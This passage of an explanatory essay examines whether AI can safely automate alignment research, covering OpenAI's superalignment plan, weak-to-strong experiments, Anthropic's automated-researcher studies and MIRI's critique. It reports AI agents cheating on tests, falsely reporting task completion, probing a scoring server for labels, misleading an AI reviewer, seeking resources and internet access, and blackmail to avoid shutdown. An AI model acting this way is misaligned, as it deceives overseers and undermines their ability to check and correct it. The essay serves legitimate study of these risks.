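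He was generally optimistic about the weaker claim, that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a language model writing an entire code base. People are bad at finding subtle bugs, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily judge whether it is real. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* reports an experiment in which a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they did unaided. The task wasn't hard for humans, though, and the model wasn't superhuman at it. How well this works on alignment research therefore depends on whether a second AI can recognize flaws in it.

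### Undetected errors

Some alignment research should be easier to check than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes between fields where progress shows up as a rising number, normal science, and conceptual work such as philosophy. He thinks a lot of alignment research is empirical and looks like normal science, which people have a pretty good record of evaluating, so he is optimistic about checking it. He is more worried about checking conceptual research. The AI company Anthropic similarly distinguishes failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, from problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

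AI companies will want to check AI's work in other sciences too, and their methods might work for alignment research. Carlsmith warns that mistakes in other sciences may do less harm, so companies could accept weaker checks. AI might also take over research in those sciences only after rapid AI progress has used up much of the time for alignment research.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, are less reassured by experiments. Their paper, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. The people and agents together estimate the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the new agent helps align its own successor. The paper assumes that the first agent isn't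 scheming. It focuses on the risk that researchers are confident but wrong, and sets aside the case where they find no solution and know it.

Developers can't test a powerful AI by giving it a real chance to cause a catastrophe. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and somebody must judge how much these reveal about the powerful AI. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgment a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, one with no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Agents trained on human ratings of such work will learn the raters' errors, and human reviewers will then tend to miss those errors.

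Scientists can often recover from bad judgment because later results expose it. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to give it up. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to recover, because the event that exposes their mistake could be the deployment of a misaligned AI. The LessWrong post *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between the directness and safety of feedback, in which releasing the system gives the most direct but least safe feedback.

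Human research has these problems as well, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Agents can write more papers than anyone has time to read carefully. Later, their arguments may use concepts that people can't follow. Once agents invent the measures of success for other research, a flaw in one measure will affect all the work that relies on it.

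An assessment can be badly wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. The paper gives the example of ten studies that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest agent always passes a test and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the odds start out even, ten passes lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now add a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. After ten passes the probability of scheming is still about 9%, and a thousand more studies based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

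This is a problem for Leike's AI reviewers, since a reviewer with the same training as the author is likely to share its blind spots. Existing methods of scalable oversight, which use AI to help people supervise difficult work, don't solve it either. In debate, for instance, two AIs argue before a human judge and break a claim into a chain of deductions. But a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain results whose errors may be related, and Bowkis and colleagues don't think existing methods can do this. If an agent picks out the few papers that matter most, people have to trust its choice. Another approach is to train agents on tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over. An agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, for example, but that won't help much if the tests don't measure honesty.

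The paper doesn't estimate how many serious errors would get through, and it describes its obstacles as open problems that researchers can work on. It suggests giving non-experts questions whose answers experts know, then measuring how much AI help improves the non-experts' judgment. It also proposes an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team tries to find them with AI assistance. So the paper doesn't establish Yudkowsky's item 30. But its argument doesn't depend on the AI being deceptive, so it would still be a reason to worry if he were wrong about item 31.

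### Cheating and deliberate deception

AI models already produce a lot of work that looks finished but isn't. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports from 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing such tasks in 29% of samples.

A much lower rate would still matter in a large project. If an AI doing alignment research cheated in only 1% of runs, about five of every 500 runs would involve cheating, and a lab would have to find those among about 495 honest ones. Any measured rate also includes only the cheating that testers caught, so it can't show how often a model fools a careful reviewer.

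Cheating doesn't have to be part of a larger plan, and so far it is often clumsy. Bowkis and colleagues note that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write down what they intend or take obviously deceptive actions. But an AI that set out to deceive its reviewers would choose flaws they were unlikely to find. For example, Leike writes in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and that a reviewer who doesn't know this will miss it in the training code.

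Leike would have reviewers throw out any work that the AI can't justify. If a program depends on a claim without evidence, an AI assistant points out the gap and people discard the program, even though it might have worked. He thinks this waste is acceptable for an automated alignment researcher because it doesn't have to compete in a market. The rule would stop many tricks, including some that nobody could have explained. But somebody has to notice that evidence is missing, and a reviewer who has never heard of the random-number trick won't ask where the random numbers came from.

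## OpenAI's superalignment plan and the results of automating alignment research

OpenAI made AI-driven alignment research its official plan in August 2022. In *Our approach to alignment research*, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that the company would train AI on human feedback, then train AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, and eventually train AI to do alignment research. Training on human feedback already worked fairly well. People preferred InstructGPT, a language model trained this way, to a model 100 times larger that wasn't. But OpenAI's models weren't yet capable enough to do alignment research.

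OpenAI admitted that its plan might fail for the reason Yudkowsky gives. The least capable models that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous unless properly aligned. If so, OpenAI wouldn't get much help from them. It also warned that using an AI assistant to help people evaluate other AI could amplify the assistant's subtle flaws.

MIRI responded that December with *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. Yudkowsky and Soares praised OpenAI for publishing a plan at all, but rejected its content and encouraged readers to write their own critiques.

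### The superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to carry out the plan, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team was to get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, and it aimed to solve alignment for superintelligence within four years. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the podcast AXRP, summarizes the plan as building a trustworthy, roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem.

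To train this researcher, the team planned to use scalable oversight and to study how models generalize from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't. It would check the result by searching automatically for bad behavior and for problems inside the network. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the team would also train misaligned models on purpose to test its methods. This test is sensible because the team would know in advance which models are misaligned, but it could miss a kind of misalignment that nobody thought to train.

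Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, discussed the announcement in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*. He doubted that OpenAI could build an AI within the narrow range of human-level ability. He thought that a less capable AI wouldn't be useful, and that OpenAI wouldn't be able to align a more capable one and might not notice until too late. He wasn't sure "human-level" AI would exist at all, because AI is so much better at some things than others. He also compared using each AI to align the next to a game of telephone, since flaws would probably carry over at each step.

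Leike said that year that nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than people, but that the team only needed to align the next generation of AI, which is much easier. Small steps make each problem easier, but they answer Mowshowitz's objection only if each new AI also finds and corrects the flaws it inherited.

### Speeding up the wrong research

In March 2022, Leike himself had raised the objection that an AI that can do alignment research can also speed up AI progress in general. He answered that labs could then move computing power to alignment.

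*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this response confusing. A company could perhaps reserve its AI researchers for alignment, but that would take unusual security and discipline, and product incentives would push the company to use them for everything. A commenter on *Introducing Superalignment* was more sympathetic. Everyone who builds AI is interested in turning computing power into intelligence without compromising alignment, but the commenter thought that how well people do this is a major factor in whether AI kills us, so alignment researchers could reasonably work on it early, even if that was controversial.

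### Weak teachers and strong students

The team published its best-known result in December 2023. Collin Burns and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people supervise AI smarter than themselves. Since no such AI existed, they used a small model in place of the people. They trained a GPT-2-level model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They hoped GPT-4 would do better than the small model, an outcome they called weak-to-strong generalization.

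They measured the performance gap recovered (PGR), the student's gain over its teacher as a share of the gain it would make with correct labels. For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the student would have scored 80% with correct labels, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75.

The students usually did better than their teachers. On language tasks, ordinary training recovered about a quarter of the gap between the GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4. Adding a training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap.

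Burns and colleagues warned that their setup might be easier than the real problem. A superhuman model may be much better at copying human mistakes than GPT-4 is at copying GPT-2's. GPT-4 had also read a great deal of human text about similar tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. They could calculate the PGR only because they had the correct labels, which nobody will have for many superhuman tasks.

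Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which counts against his hope that labs would move it to alignment when they needed to. He joined Anthropic the same month to continue the work.

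### Leike's case in 2026

By January 2026 Leike was more optimistic than ever. In *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", he recalls being nervous in early 2025, when companies were using much more reinforcement learning and some of the resulting models lied or cheated on programming tests. Then the models improved. Anthropic runs a test in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did much better on it than the models Anthropic had released in May. Training on a fairly simple set of data had also essentially eliminated behavior such as blackmailing people to avoid shutdown.

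Leike says this is still alignment "on easy mode", because people can understand what the models produce. His team spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria for success and made little progress. Automated alignment research is one of those tasks. He hopes to get around this by automating the parts that researchers can score, such as weak-to-strong generalization, and by writing detailed grading criteria for others. If AI has poor judgment about which ideas to pursue, a lab can let it try a great many of them and repeat the most interesting experiments.

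By then Claude wrote almost all of the team's research code and read most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. That suggests the tools speed up research usefully but are far from replacing the researchers.

A reader replied that a lab can't separate the parts of research that need judgment from the parts it can score. An AI writing ordinary code still decides what to plot and which odd results to mention, so people would have to check everything. The reader also worried, as Bowkis and colleagues do, that closely related models would make the same mistakes.

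### Nine agents and an $18,000 bill

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents researched weak-to-strong generalization. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Leike, describes nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. People gave each agent a broad research direction, and the agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, using small open models as teacher and student.

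Two of the human authors had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, with 800 combined hours of work costing about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because at eight hours a day the two people would have worked 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were adapting old methods rather than looking for new ones. But at $22 an hour for each agent, a lab can afford far more hours of work from AI than from people.

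The agents also found ways to cheat. They sent their predictions to a server that returned a score, and some changed a single answer to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. On programming problems, the agents ran the code to see if it worked instead of learning from the weak teacher, as they were supposed to.

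Wen and colleagues had tried hard to make the tests resistant to cheating, but none of them predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that people can't think of everything a capable AI might try. But the researchers caught these tricks afterwards. They also spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them, as Leike would expect. They think the agents will eventually produce ideas that are harder to check.

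The results carried over unevenly. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but not on programming. Anthropic also used its production training system to try a method on Claude Sonnet 4. The method had earlier scored 0.78, but this time the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied it badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents started with.

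### Fixing ten known failures

A second Anthropic experiment, in August 2026, was closer to what AI companies do before releasing a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten problems in small open models. These included deception, helping with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

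Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Its score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, averaged over several benchmarks so that the score was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success). These figures come from the paper's first version, which had the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

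For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people attempted, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem. An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding GPUs, and a researcher cost $150. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

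Of the 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating that the monitors caught. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases, the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its code. One agent planned to copy the style of a forbidden benchmark and "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". This is a small example of what Yudkowsky predicts, an AI deceiving a reviewer about alignment research, though none of these eight attempts produced a leading method. Chen and colleagues add that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

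These methods generalized better than the April methods. They improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also usually improved results in tests with Petri, a tool that tests models in long, adversarial conversations. Methods that agents developed against only one benchmark did not generalize.

The part most like Leike's plan used a weaker model to help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some but not most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet had been optimizing for Petri, so Petri wasn't an independent check.

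This does help with aligning a successor, but it is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's argument because people had already identified the ten failures and built ways to measure them. Chen and colleagues note that the agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark.

### Who designs the test

In the August experiment, Anthropic's agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) seems to conflict with this result. It found that when AI agents created benchmarks, people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. The results probably differ because Anthropic's agents already had a score to improve, while the agents in the October paper had to work out what was worth measuring.

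The same researchers built HackBench, which tests whether AI agents can locate cheating in research. Current agents didn't do it well enough. This result matters more for Yudkowsky's claim about checking than a high score on a known benchmark does, because Leike is counting on AI reviewers to point out flaws that people miss.

### What the labs plan now

OpenAI no longer has a superalignment team, but it has kept much of the plan. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successful ones needed human intervention at least once. OpenAI wants a full AI researcher by March 2028, about eight months after the superalignment team's deadline. The goal in 2023 was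 an automated alignment researcher, but alignment is now one of the uses for an automated AI researcher, which is roughly what critics of the original plan feared.

Events at OpenAI that summer provide some evidence on whether a lab will move computing power to safety. In July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Most of the computing power still going to reinforcement learning experiments on its strongest models, the Astra class, was for testing safety and security fixes. So a lab can move computing power to safety, as Leike hoped, at least in an emergency. In August, new security restrictions helped cut the Astra class's share of computing power by another 59% in a week. About 85% of the computing power this freed went to work on other models.

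Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains the plan in *An Alien Mind*. He wants to build an automated researcher, work with it on alignment, and keep people involved as AI improves itself. He says progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to overall progress in AI, so the two are hard to speed up separately. GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but OpenAI's main way of monitoring models, reading their written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes for voluntary slowdowns and international coordination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, calls this an excellent warning.

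Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says that safety research needs automation to keep pace with AI that increasingly builds itself. The company plans to work next on subtler failures and on the models it releases. Some of its staff are less confident. The journalist Yashar Ali (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, said the company still had no plan to solve the problem, and that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%.

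### MIRI's replies

None of this has reassured MIRI. In *The Problem* (August 2025), Bensinger and colleagues wrote that they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods or understanding. A year later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien pointed to that summer's incidents, in which groups of OpenAI's agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. Those incidents count against Leike's January claim that there was solid evidence labs could manage misalignment as they scaled up reinforcement learning. They also show that an AI can cause serious trouble well before it can solve alignment, although people survived and were able to respond.

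Better scores from automated researchers probably wouldn't change Yudkowsky's mind, because the failure he described to Patel appears only with the first system whose safety depends on the AI's alignment scheme. The 2026 experiments were all on systems whose failure people could survive. If the agents had failed even on those systems, that would have been strong evidence against Leike's view, but both men would predict that the agents would succeed.
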